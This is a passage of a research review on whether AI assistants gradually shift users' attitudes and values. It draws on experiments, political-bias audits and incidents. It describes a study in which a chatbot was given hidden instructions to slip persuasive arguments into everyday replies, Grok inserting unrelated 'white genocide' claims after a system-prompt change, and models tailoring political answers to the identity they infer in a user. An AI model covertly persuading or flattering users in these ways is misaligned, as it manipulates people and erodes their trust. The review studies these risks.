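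One theory is that a single prompt brings a value to mind only briefly, while repeated prompts gradually build a new habit of interpreting events. An assistant could supply that repetition over years of questions about work, money and children. None of the chatbot experiments lasted long enough to test this.

### Measuring a lasting change

Researchers would need to run a randomised experiment for months or years to detect a lasting change. Comparing heavy and light users isn't enough. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a four-week experiment in which the assigned type of chatbot use had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have been doing worse to begin with.

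Comparing age groups has a similar weakness. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* explains that a survey at one point in time can't separate the effects of ageing, generation and life events. A twenty-year-old who has always had an assistant will differ from a sixty-year-old for many reasons besides the assistant.

For *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers working with OpenAI had people talk to an AI every day for a month, and randomly chose whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. They studied whether people would come to prefer sharing their feelings with an AI or a human, but a similar experiment could include a questionnaire about values.

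The questionnaire would have to cover the whole circle, and participants would need to answer it several times both before and after they used the assistant, so that passing moods averaged out. Some of the surveys should come weeks after the last conversation. Researchers should also present dilemmas that participants had never discussed with the assistant, and observe real choices, such as how much time or money people give away. A change in values should appear in all of these measures, while a remembered argument would mostly affect answers about the original subject.

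Such a study would also need many more people. If answers a year apart correlate at 0.53, as in the Dutch survey, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. They would have to recruit more than that, because some participants would drop out during the year.

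## How long the effects last and whether they add up

Most of the change from a single persuasive conversation fades within months, though a small part can last for most of a year. Researchers know much less about whether later conversations build on what remains. In the longest test of covert persuasion in everyday use, eight weeks of hidden arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Over ten years, the influence could be negligible or substantial, depending on how quickly each small change fades. Trust in assistants and reliance on them have changed more clearly, sometimes within days.

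### What remains after one conversation

Researchers measure retention by asking participants the same questions again later. If a conversation raises average support for a housing law to 10 points above the control group's, and the gap is 4 points a month later, retention is 40 percent.

In the British experiments of 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again surveyed 2,782 participants from the experiments that compared AI with debaters and canvassers. This was five to ten months after their conversations, and about ten months for most people.

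| Persuader | Effect right after, in points | Effect 5 to 10 months later, in points | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

The margin of error puts the remaining AI effect between 0.4 and 3.3 points, so anywhere from about 3 to 26 percent of the initial effect could have lasted. The remaining human effect is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's advantage over people shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5.

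These results help to answer a common doubt about persuasion experiments, that participants may just say what they think the researchers want to hear. An answer given to please a researcher would probably not last ten months. The AI also retained at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did. The researchers had reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster, because its long, rapid messages may have left people less time to think of objections, and opinions formed with less thought tend to be less stable.

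The effect on donations did not last. About four and a half months after talking to Claude or a professional canvasser about Save the Children, participants received a new £1 bonus and could again give any part of it to the charity. Neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

Some other changes have faded more slowly. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that the effect of their conversations about conspiracy theories had not faded after two months. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people in which a reflective dialogue with an AI raised intellectual humility (the recognition that one's own views might be wrong) by about 0.4 SD. The estimated effect was the same size two weeks later, but the margin of error is wide enough that up to half of it could have disappeared. Teng and colleagues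 reported that moral judgments were still different after two weeks, although regression to the mean could explain much of the difference.

In a side test, Velez and colleagues tracked the fading almost week by week. In July 2026, before their experiment on basic income, they randomly gave 4,423 users of their chatbot one of two versions. When social media came up, one version argued that it was good for mental health, and the other gave a balanced account. They paid people to discuss the subject with the chatbot and asked them five questions about it, then repeated the questions over the next nine weeks. The two groups' answers differed by 0.17 SD at first, 0.10 after three weeks, and between 0.06 and 0.08 from the fifth week to the eighth. By the ninth week the difference was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

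One of the five answers showed a different pattern over time. People who had talked to the favourable version were less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. That gap fell by about half in three weeks but then stayed close to 0.1 SD until the eighth week. People may rarely hear what scientists think about social media, so a false impression could go uncorrected for a long time. However, the researchers did not preregister this test, and one item out of five may stand out by chance.

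### A simple model of accumulation

Suppose that an assistant pushes the office worker's attitude to the housing law in the same direction every week, and that part of the accumulated shift fades between one week and the next. Then:

next week's shift = r × this week's shift + w

Here r is weekly retention, the share of the shift that survives a week, and w is the weekly push. The shift grows until the amount that fades each week equals the amount the assistant adds. At that point, this week's shift and next week's are the same, which gives:

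ceiling = w/(1 − r)

A weekly push of 0.02 SD is equivalent, on average, to one conversation every 18 weeks that is as effective as the overt one about basic income, which moved people by 0.36 SD. The table shows how weekly pushes of this size add up at three rates of retention.

| Weekly retention (r) | Share of one push left after four weeks | Shift after eight weeks | Shift after one year | Ceiling |
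|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 41% | 0.08 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.1 SD |
| 0.9 | 66% | 0.11 SD | 0.20 SD | 0.2 SD |
| 0.99 | 96% | 0.15 SD | 0.81 SD | 2 SD |

The maximum shift is ten times larger at 0.99 than at 0.9, but after eight weeks the two shifts differ by only 0.04 SD. A short experiment could therefore miss a difference that becomes large over ten years. At 0.9, nearly all the change happens in the first year, and continuing the same push after that only maintains it. At 0.99, it takes more than a year to reach half the maximum.

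These numbers are illustrative and shouldn't be read as a forecast. The model assumes that the push never changes in size or direction and that every part of the shift fades at the same rate. It also leaves out that people may get used to an argument, look for objections or hear the other side more often as their own views move, any of which would lower the ceiling. A shift of 2 SD would take someone from the middle of the population to about the 98th percentile, and many questionnaires don't leave room for a whole population to move that far. On the other hand, someone who comes to trust the assistant more might consult it more often and give its answers more weight, which would increase w.

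### Fast and slow fading

The British follow-ups don't fit a single rate of fading. If about 40 percent of an effect remains after a month, it keeps about 80 percent of its size each week. At that rate, less than a hundredth of 1 percent would remain after ten months, but the later follow-up found 14 percent. Comparing the two figures is risky because they come from experiments with different models and issues. Still, they suggest that part of an opinion change disappears quickly while the rest lasts much longer, a pattern also seen in the answers about scientists and social media.

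This can be added to the model by splitting each push in two. Suppose 60 percent of it halves every week, and the other 40 percent has a weekly retention of 0.975. About 39 percent of a push would then remain after a month and 13 percent after ten months, close to what the British researchers found. With the same weekly push of 0.02 SD, the ceiling is:

0.02 × (0.6/0.5 + 0.4/0.025) = 0.02 × 17.2 ≈ 0.34 SD

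The shift would reach about half its ceiling in six months. More than nine tenths of that ceiling comes from the part of each conversation's effect that fades slowly, although it is the smaller part. A survey taken straight after a conversation measures both parts together, so two conversations with the same immediate effect could have very different effects over ten years.

This calculation still assumes that the tenth conversation on a subject adds as much as the first. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the questions for future research. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) already provides some suitable data. It contains the conversations of 770 Italian adults who each talked to one model about one topic, once a week for four weeks. The topics were climate change, anxiety about mathematics and health misinformation. After each session, participants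 rated how much it had changed their opinion and how firmly they still held their original view.

The dataset is limited for this purpose because every participant talked to an AI about their topic, so no comparison group shows how opinions would have moved without it. Participants may also misjudge how much they have changed. The researchers told the models to point out fallacies in people's arguments, not to argue for a fixed position, so the models may not always have pushed opinions in the same direction. Only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered completed everything, and they were probably unusually willing to keep talking.

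### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The experiment by Velez and colleagues is the best test so far of repeated persuasion in ordinary use. The researchers emailed nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The researchers built a chatbot with the usual commercial features, such as web search, voice conversations and file uploads. People who already used an AI could give the new chatbot a document describing their preferences, so that it would know something about them from the start.

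For the first four weeks, participants did weekly tasks with the chatbot, such as planning trips and checking political claims. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, overtaking their trust in AI in general. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,422 of the 3,160 active users to the covert chatbot for eight weeks. The other 1,738 used the ordinary version, and 632 of them were due to have the overt conversation at the end. Everyone earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

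The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to everyday subjects like jobs and money. The hidden instructions allowed the chatbot only one or two sentences of argument per conversation, and only if they fitted naturally. If the argument came in the last paragraph of a reply and a second model judged it forced, the system deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

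At the end of the eight weeks, 2,566 people answered three questions about basic income. The covert effect, measured against everyone who had used the ordinary version, was 0.034 SD, about a tenth of the overt conversation's effect of 0.36 SD.

### Why the covert effect was so small

Both models that ran the chatbot could persuade people. In a separate test with 1,000 people, one direct conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5. The effect in everyday use was much smaller for several reasons, and the results allow a rough estimate of how much each contributed.

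| Who the estimate covers | Effect |
|---|---|
| Overt conversation, measured immediately | 0.36 SD |
| Covert argument, people it reached who had an opening for it in the last 24 hours | 0.14 SD |
| Covert argument, everyone it reached | 0.068 SD |
| Covert argument, everyone assigned to it | 0.034 SD |

Limited reach explains the last step in the table. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations, and after five weeks it had raised it with just a third of the group. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and a set of suggested questions about money to the home page. These additions nearly doubled the share reached, but 40 percent of the group still never saw basic income mentioned. At the earlier pace, reaching that many people would have taken another 11 weeks.

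Most political subjects would have given the chatbot even fewer chances to argue its assigned side. Everyday money and work came up in 4.5 percent of conversations and economic problems in 1.8 percent, but the war in Iran came up in only 0.7 percent, immigration in 0.3 percent and abortion in 0.04 percent. Even when the chatbot mentioned its assigned subject, it didn't always make the intended argument. Chatbots instructed to oppose basic income often began by describing its benefits. On average, a person in the covert group had only 1.2 conversations in eight weeks in which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side.

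The table's middle rows suggest that fading matters too. Some people had a recent opening for the argument, meaning a conversation about a subject like jobs or taxes in the 24 hours before they finished the survey. The effect on them was about twice the average for everyone reached. For people with an opening in the previous week, the effect on those reached was 0.087 SD, not much more than the overall figure. One would expect this pattern if much of the change disappeared within days. But the researchers did not assign people to have recent conversations about money, and the people who had them may have been easier to persuade for other reasons. The researchers also made this comparison after seeing the main results.

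Even the recent covert arguments had less than half the effect of the overt conversation. They were much shorter, with a median of 54 words in the sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 words in the overt chat. They also came up while people were working on something else. If the office worker asks for help with a household budget, she will probably be thinking about her bills when she reads two sentences on basic income, and she has no reason to discuss them. The overt conversation gave people time to raise objections and hear an answer to each one.

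### Whether the covert effect grew

Velez and colleagues also asked one question about basic income every week during the eight weeks. Seven weekly estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, with no sign of growth. This is only weak evidence against accumulation, because each estimate had a margin of error of nearly 0.04 SD in either direction, so a gradual rise to 0.034 SD would have been very hard to detect. Most of the group also had not encountered the argument before the last three weeks.

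The researchers also looked for accumulation by using each person's first four weeks of conversations to predict how many openings they would give the chatbot. The third of the group with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their attitudes did not move further. Again, the estimate is too imprecise to show whether effects add up, since it is compatible with extra openings having no effect and with an increase as large as the whole average effect. People who often discuss money and work may also have firmer opinions about basic income, which could hide the effect of hearing more arguments.

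In the simple model, the long-run effect depends heavily on how much of the change is retained from week to week, which remains uncertain. If the covert chatbot delivered an equal push every week and the true effect after eight weeks was 0.034 SD, a weekly retention of 0.8 implies a weekly push of about 0.008 SD. The attitude would then never move more than 0.04 SD, however long the persuasion continued. With a retention of 0.99, the weekly push was only about 0.004 SD, but the ceiling is 0.44 SD. That is more than the overt conversation achieved, though it would take many years to approach. The recent-openings comparison and the British one-month follow-up both point towards the lower retention, while the British ten-month follow-up suggests that some of the change fades slowly enough to build up.

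### Whether users noticed

After a chatbot covertly argued about basic income for eight weeks, users' opinions of the chatbot had changed more than their opinions of basic income. Compared with users of the ordinary version, they rated the chatbot 0.13 SD higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD higher for bias. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages during the experiment.

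These differences are small, each a little over a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, so most users probably noticed nothing. People noticed the overt persuasion far more, rating that conversation 1.55 SD higher than an ordinary chat for trying to persuade them and 1.28 SD higher for bias. The covert chatbot was therefore about a tenth as noticeable as the overt one, and also about a tenth as persuasive. In this experiment, hiding the argument did not produce much more influence than arguing openly for the same amount of suspicion.

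Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to persuade its users both effectively and secretly, because stronger or more frequent arguments would be easier to detect and might drive customers away. The risk of losing customers depends on whether they have a practical alternative. An office worker whose assistant holds ten years of her records might tolerate a little suspected bias rather than switch.

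### How far the eight-week result applies

The experiment covered one issue, and some of its features probably made persuasion easier than usual. Few participants had strong opinions about basic income, and the researchers paid them to have many conversations and added prompts about the economy. Velez and colleagues expect a smaller effect on a polarised subject or in a prominent election.

Other features of the study probably made persuasion harder. The researchers deliberately wrote restrained instructions and used only a system prompt, whereas a company could also use post-training to make a model more persuasive. The participants were all adults who had used the chatbot for only four weeks beforehand and had agreed to take part in a study that might expose them to persuasive information. The results therefore provide little evidence about how an assistant would influence a teenager who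 has used it since the age of nine.

The comparison also favours the overt conversation because the researchers measured its effect within minutes, while many of the covert arguments were days or weeks old when people answered the final survey. If the overt effect faded as quickly as in the British studies, it would fall from 0.36 SD to about 0.14 SD in a month and 0.05 SD in ten months, when it would be only slightly above the covert effect. Velez and colleagues planned another survey four weeks later that could have tested this, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

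The experiment also didn't test a broad slant across many topics. An instruction about basic income can affect only conversations that come near the subject. If an assistant consistently gave more weight to independence than to tradition, that slant could shape its answers about jobs, money, parenting and marriage, which the office worker asks about far more often than any one policy. Each answer might have a tiny effect on a particular attitude, but all of them could push the user toward valuing independence over tradition. Velez and colleagues point out that such a slant would also leave more evidence for outside auditors, who could compare an assistant's answers across subjects and over time. It is unknown whether it would change users more than the hidden arguments about basic income did.

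### Trust, closeness and reliance

Longer studies have found clearer changes in how people feel about an assistant and how they use it. In the five-day relationship-advice trial by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the 992 participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session, rated it as more competent and useful, and said they were more likely to follow its advice. They also shared more personal details.

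Personalisation explained little of this. At first, people whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions, or had been given a questionnaire about them, were less inclined to take its advice, perhaps because it is unsettling when an unfamiliar chatbot already seems to know things about you. That difference narrowed over the following days.

By the end of the week, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Those who had used the version without personal information, or the one that remembered earlier sessions, had become less comfortable asking people, but those whose chatbot had read the questionnaire had not. Participants had also become more accepting of people seeking advice, care or friendship from a chatbot, or telling it intimate things. The chatbot had no instructions to promote these changes in social attitudes.

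Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so it can't show how they would have answered after five days without one. Some of the increase may come from participants getting used to the task, and five days is too short to tell whether the trend would continue.

A trial suggests that some feelings about a chatbot weaken with repeated use while others strengthen. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. By adjusting the model's internal activity, the researchers made some versions warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth.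 Over the month, people came to feel less understood by their chatbot, whichever version they had, but sadder each week when the conversations ended.

How much people relied on the chatbot depended more on what they discussed than on how warm it was. The researchers measured reliance by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and whether they acted on what it told them. People assigned to talk about emotional matters scored 7 points higher on reliance than people assigned to debate British policy in the first week, and 10 points higher in the fourth. A user can therefore come to depend more on an assistant while enjoying it less, so a drop in enjoyment doesn't mean that the assistant's influence is falling.

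Kirk and colleagues also found a change in belief that appeared only with repeated use. After a month, people who had talked to the warm versions were about 5 points more inclined than those with the cold versions to believe that AI is really conscious. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the difference was about 1 point and could have been chance. The researchers conclude that changing beliefs about AI in general takes repeated interactions. But they surveyed the single-conversation group a month after that conversation, and the daily users soon after their last one. One conversation might have had a similar effect that faded before the survey, so the result doesn't prove that the effects of separate conversations added up.

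*AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, a study done with OpenAI, gives the best evidence that using an assistant changes where people turn for support. Before and after 28 days of conversations with ChatGPT, 981 people said whether they would choose an AI, a human or both to discuss personal issues. The share choosing an AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent.

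| Assigned conversations | Would choose an AI, before → after | Change in share choosing a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | −10.3 points |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | −5.4 points |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | −1.5 points |

Because participants were randomly assigned, the differences between the rows are better evidence of the conversations' effects than the overall change is. The non-personal group, which asked practical questions for a month, almost kept its original preferences. The open-ended group, which most resembles everyday users, moved nearly as far towards AI as the group with personal topics, even though fewer than a tenth of its conversations were mainly about emotional support. However, the open-ended group's decline in choosing a human was too small to distinguish clearly from the non-personal group's. People whose chatbot validated their feelings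 more often were also more likely to choose an AI afterwards, but they may have received more validation because they confided in it more.

Participants said whom they would turn to, but the researchers did not check whom they actually turned to in the following months. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, many dropped out or did not use the chatbot enough to be counted. If the preference lasts, each personal conversation could make the next one a little more likely, and the weekly push in the simple model would then grow instead of staying constant.

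Greater trust might also make each answer more persuasive, but the evidence is weak. In the experiment on basic income, the covert effect was 0.060 SD among people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand and 0.021 SD among those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Akbulut et al. and Kirk et al. tracked changes in people's trust or reliance, but did not test whether the same people became easier to persuade about politics or values.

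## How alike assistants are and who sets their slant

Small influences matter more to a country when they all push the same way. Suppose 10 million voters are split evenly over the housing law, each consults one adviser, and advisers persuade 2 percent of the voters who disagree with them. If half of the advisers favour the law and half oppose it, about 50,000 voters switch in each direction, and chance typically leaves a margin of a few hundred votes. If everyone instead consults one assistant that favours the law and is equally persuasive, 100,000 opponents become supporters, nobody switches the other way, and the law wins by 200,000 votes.

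Real assistants fall somewhere in between. If 60 percent of voters used assistants that favoured the law and 40 percent used assistants that opposed it, the law would gain 20,000 supporters. The effect on the country therefore depends on whether rival products lean the same way and whether each product leans the same way for all its users. A national curriculum raises a similar question, because it puts the same material in front of nearly every child.

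### Which way the models lean

Researchers usually measure a model's politics by giving it a questionnaire written for people. The Political Compass Test, for example, scores responses to 62 statements on an economic scale and a social one. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave this test to six leading models, along with a Pew quiz and 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys. They compared the models' answers to the survey questions with those of Democrats and Republicans. All six models leaned left on all three tests. Their answers were closer to Democrats' on 57 to 63 percent of the survey questions, and on 75 to 82 percent of the 293 that divided the parties most.

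Studies using other methods mostly find the same leftward lean. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through multi-stage role-played conversations. Seven leaned left, by 19 to 39 points on a scale from −100 to +100, while Grok's average was too close to zero to count as a lean. In the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views.

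Most of this research is American, and "left" means different things in other countries. Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, therefore had models vote on motions that parliaments had already decided, which allows direct comparison with a country's parties. In Denmark, researchers asked several leading chatbots to take positions on statements from the tests that help voters choose a candidate, and concluded that chatbots are biased and that nobody should use them for political advice (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*, 2026).

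Models also resemble one another in their broader values. Rahman and colleagues review studies that used different questionnaires, languages and moral dilemmas, and report that commercial models consistently express values similar to those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. The pattern holds when the questions are reworded or translated, although the values a model expresses also vary with the task and partly mirror the user's own.

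### Questionnaires and ordinary conversation

A multiple-choice test makes a model pick one side where it might otherwise describe several, and few users ask an assistant to choose between "agree" and "strongly disagree". *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that one model gave neutral answers with several perspectives to all 84 of the paper's open-ended prompts, and argues that the left lean found in earlier studies may come from the test format.

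Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass Test to eight freely available models under 300 combinations of test conditions. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but their positions depended heavily on the wording and language of the instructions and on the required answer format, so a single run of the test is weak evidence about a model.

Törnberg and Schimmel found that models' answers also depend on who seems to be asking. They repeated the 500 most partisan survey questions after adding a sentence that began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view". The share of questions on which models were closer to Democrats fell from 70–77 percent to 14–43 percent. When the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to 85–93 percent.

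The models seem to treat someone who gives no identity as a progressive. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked them to describe the person asking the questions, 94 percent of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75 percent of the time. An audit may therefore partly measure a model's guess about the auditor. However, a model's account of its own behaviour is not reliable evidence of what causes it, and a user who reveals nothing would still get left-leaning answers to these questions.

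Arya, a model that the right-wing social network Gab built to be conservative, shows how much a model's quiz answers can differ from its answers to open questions. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Arya gave conservative answers to almost every quiz question, though it changed its answer on 42.5 percent of questions when asked again. In a later Washington Post test with open questions, it gave purely left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as purely right-leaning ones. Gab may have changed the model between the two tests, or the training may have altered its quiz answers more than its answers to open questions.

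### Company tests and independent tests

AI companies mostly test whether a model treats both political sides equally. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests across 150 topics. The requests in each pair came from opposite political sides, such as one about Democratic health policy and one about Republican. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the model had answered both with similar depth, engagement and evidence. Most models scored above 90 percent. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95 and 96 percent for two newer versions of Claude.

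OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, written with different political slants. GPT-5 graded the answers for faults such as covering only one side or presenting a political opinion as the model's own. Bias was about 30 percent lower in the GPT-5 models than in their predecessors. OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's replies showed any sign of political bias. But most replies aren't about politics. If about 4 percent are, roughly the share of political conversations in Zu's records, the estimate implies bias in fewer than 1 in 400 political replies.

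Independent tests have found much more. In the Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked six models questions on subjects such as the death penalty and the electoral college, with a limit of 30 words per answer. A reporter then recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the figures for each model.

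For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected models' default answers to 200 questions on 20 divisive issues. The questions came from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry. Then 7,434 Americans gave their own position on an issue and rated an answer without knowing which model had written it. The table shows, on a 100-point scale, how much higher approval was among people on the more liberal side of the issues.

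| Model family | Answers with only left-leaning arguments | Liberal lead in approval, in points | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 80% | 12 | 89% |
| DeepSeek | 70% | – | – |
| Claude | 43% | 6 | 94–95% |
| Grok | 40% | 1 | 96% |
| Gemini | 7% | 7 | 97% |
| Llama | – | 10 | 66% |

The columns cover different versions of the models, but they probably differ mainly because a model can write equally good essays for two sides on request and still take the liberal position when someone asks an open question. The office worker is more likely to ask what is good or bad about the housing law than to request an essay in its defence, so even-handedness scores don't measure part of what would influence her.

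Google and OpenAI told Schaul that they could not reproduce the Post's results, and Anthropic objected that people don't normally use Claude this way and that it usually has more room for context. The Post's 30-word limit may well push a model to choose a side, but Gemini presented both sides in 93 percent of its answers under the same limit, and Stray and colleagues found a liberal lean in four of five models without imposing it. A general conservative dislike of AI can't explain their result either, because when they had GPT write one short paragraph for each side, approval was 69 points among liberals and 68 among conservatives.

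The company tests also have weaknesses. Anthropic tested some models with their system prompts and others without, and its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows that Llama's low score depended partly on which model did the grading. Political answers can be inaccurate as well as biased. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

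An average can also hide opposite leanings on different issues. Grok's average was near zero, but Stray and colleagues found that its answers pleased liberals more on abortion and universal basic income, and conservatives more on deportation and transgender athletes. Someone voting on one of those issues could still get a slanted answer about it.

### Similar answers and similar writing

Rival models also resemble each other on subjects with no political content. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close the lists were. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with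 our".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they will score as similar even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent still exceeded 0.8, the original study's main similarity threshold. Pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is probably real. But no one gave the same requests to people, whose answers may also be alike. Judging by its title, *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) argues that this kind of score also depends on the length of the answers.

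Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, and 80.5 percent of them compared time to a river. Metaphors for time were among the least varied of the 12 subjects tested, and changing the prompt increased the variety. Still, someone who switches assistants for a fresh opinion may get much the same answer.

People who write with these models also produce more similar text. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews several experiments. In one, essays written with a model's help varied less across authors. In another, ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more alike. An analysis of 880,000 texts found that style became more uniform while the core content stayed the same. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which AI suggestions drew non-Western users towards Western ways of writing unless they asked for something else.

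People who write alike may still hold different beliefs, and assistants don't always make people more alike. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the advice people wrote did not become detectably more similar, even though it kept words and ideas from their separate conversations with a chatbot. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that a single general-purpose assistant may make writers more alike, while several specialised ones could give them a wider range of ideas.

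### Assistants that adapt to each user

Personalisation and sycophancy counteract a common slant. In the example of the 10 million voters, the vote would stay tied if each assistant supported what its user already thought. The answers that models gave to self-declared Republicans show how much one sentence about a user can change a model's answers. An assistant with ten years of the office worker's questions may be able to infer her politics without being told.

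It is unclear how much of this happens in ordinary use, because Törnberg and Schimmel used multiple-choice questions and an explicit statement of identity. OpenAI did find that emotionally charged questions made its models' answers more biased, and that strongly liberal questions had a larger effect than strongly conservative ones. Törnberg and Schimmel found the opposite asymmetry, with movement to the right about eight times as large as movement to the left. But OpenAI graded how one-sided written answers were, whereas Törnberg and Schimmel measured how far multiple-choice answers moved. Those answers started close to the Democratic ones, so they had little room to move further left. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, where users discussed real decisions, an ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together.

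Companies have some reason to offer each side its own version. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that the default ChatGPT should be as neutral as possible but that users should be able to personalise it, since people disagree about what is neutral. The commercial pressure may be modest, though. Stray and colleagues found that approval fell by less than 10 percent when people got a balanced answer instead of one on their own side. The drop was much larger on a few issues, such as abortion, where it was 26 percent among conservatives.

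### Who can change the slant

A model's leanings begin with the text it learns from. Brookings attributes models' left lean partly to Reddit and Wikipedia text in their training data, and companies can decide how much of it to include. Shared sources could also explain why competitors resemble each other. The Decoder suggests that Grok often leans left because its developer, xAI, trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or even on their output.

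Post-training gives a company more direct control. Anthropic, for example, rewards Claude during training for chosen traits, one of which is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as liberal or conservative. The quickest method is the system prompt, which can change the answers every user gets at once, without retraining. In research by the Polarization Research Lab, a short instruction to be neutral made answers seem less left-leaning, particularly to Republicans.

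In May 2025, xAI's Grok began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, as Velez and colleagues recount. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and started publishing Grok's prompts. Users noticed the claims because they had nothing to do with the questions. A change that affected only answers to questions about South Africa would have been harder to notice.

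Two months later, Elon Musk, who controls xAI, changed Grok openly. According to Brookings, Musk promised a fix after Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and the next day's version named low birth rates instead. A New York Times comparison found that more than half of Grok's answers to a set of political questions moved right between May and July. In Schaul's test, published in June 2026, Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Its answers on transgender rights were purely right-leaning and matched Musk's public position, which The Decoder takes as a sign of deliberate intervention on that topic.

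Governments can also set limits. In China, interim rules that took effect in August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms national unity. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers had to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and make sure it refused at least 95 percent of them. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. These rules seem to restrict particular subjects more than they shape a model's general outlook, since DeepSeek, a Chinese model, gave purely left-leaning answers to 70 percent of Schaul's American questions.

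A US executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts. The order doesn't regulate the chatbots that companies sell to the public, but companies often use the same underlying models for those chatbots and for their government products. Fortune (2025) also describes complaints of bias as a serious business risk for these companies.

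The order's idea of neutrality is disputed. Brookings points out that the order lists the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism as examples of ideological bias. Andrew Hall, a Stanford political scientist, complains in *AI’s Political Architecture* that the administration's effort doesn't explain how to measure bias, which in practice leaves that to technology executives. The order has had little visible effect on the best-known models so far. Brookings found no meaningful move to the right after the change of government except in Grok, and most of the models Schaul tested in 2026 still leaned left.

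### The proposed feedback loop

A slant could also strengthen without anyone choosing it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that models learn opinions from people, repeat them to other people, and learn them again from the people they have influenced. Suppose the office worker tells her assistant that the housing law will lower rents. The company trains the next version on conversations like hers, and that version tells her that rents will probably fall. If she takes this as independent confirmation, she counts her own opinion twice and becomes more confident, and the version after that learns from her increased confidence.

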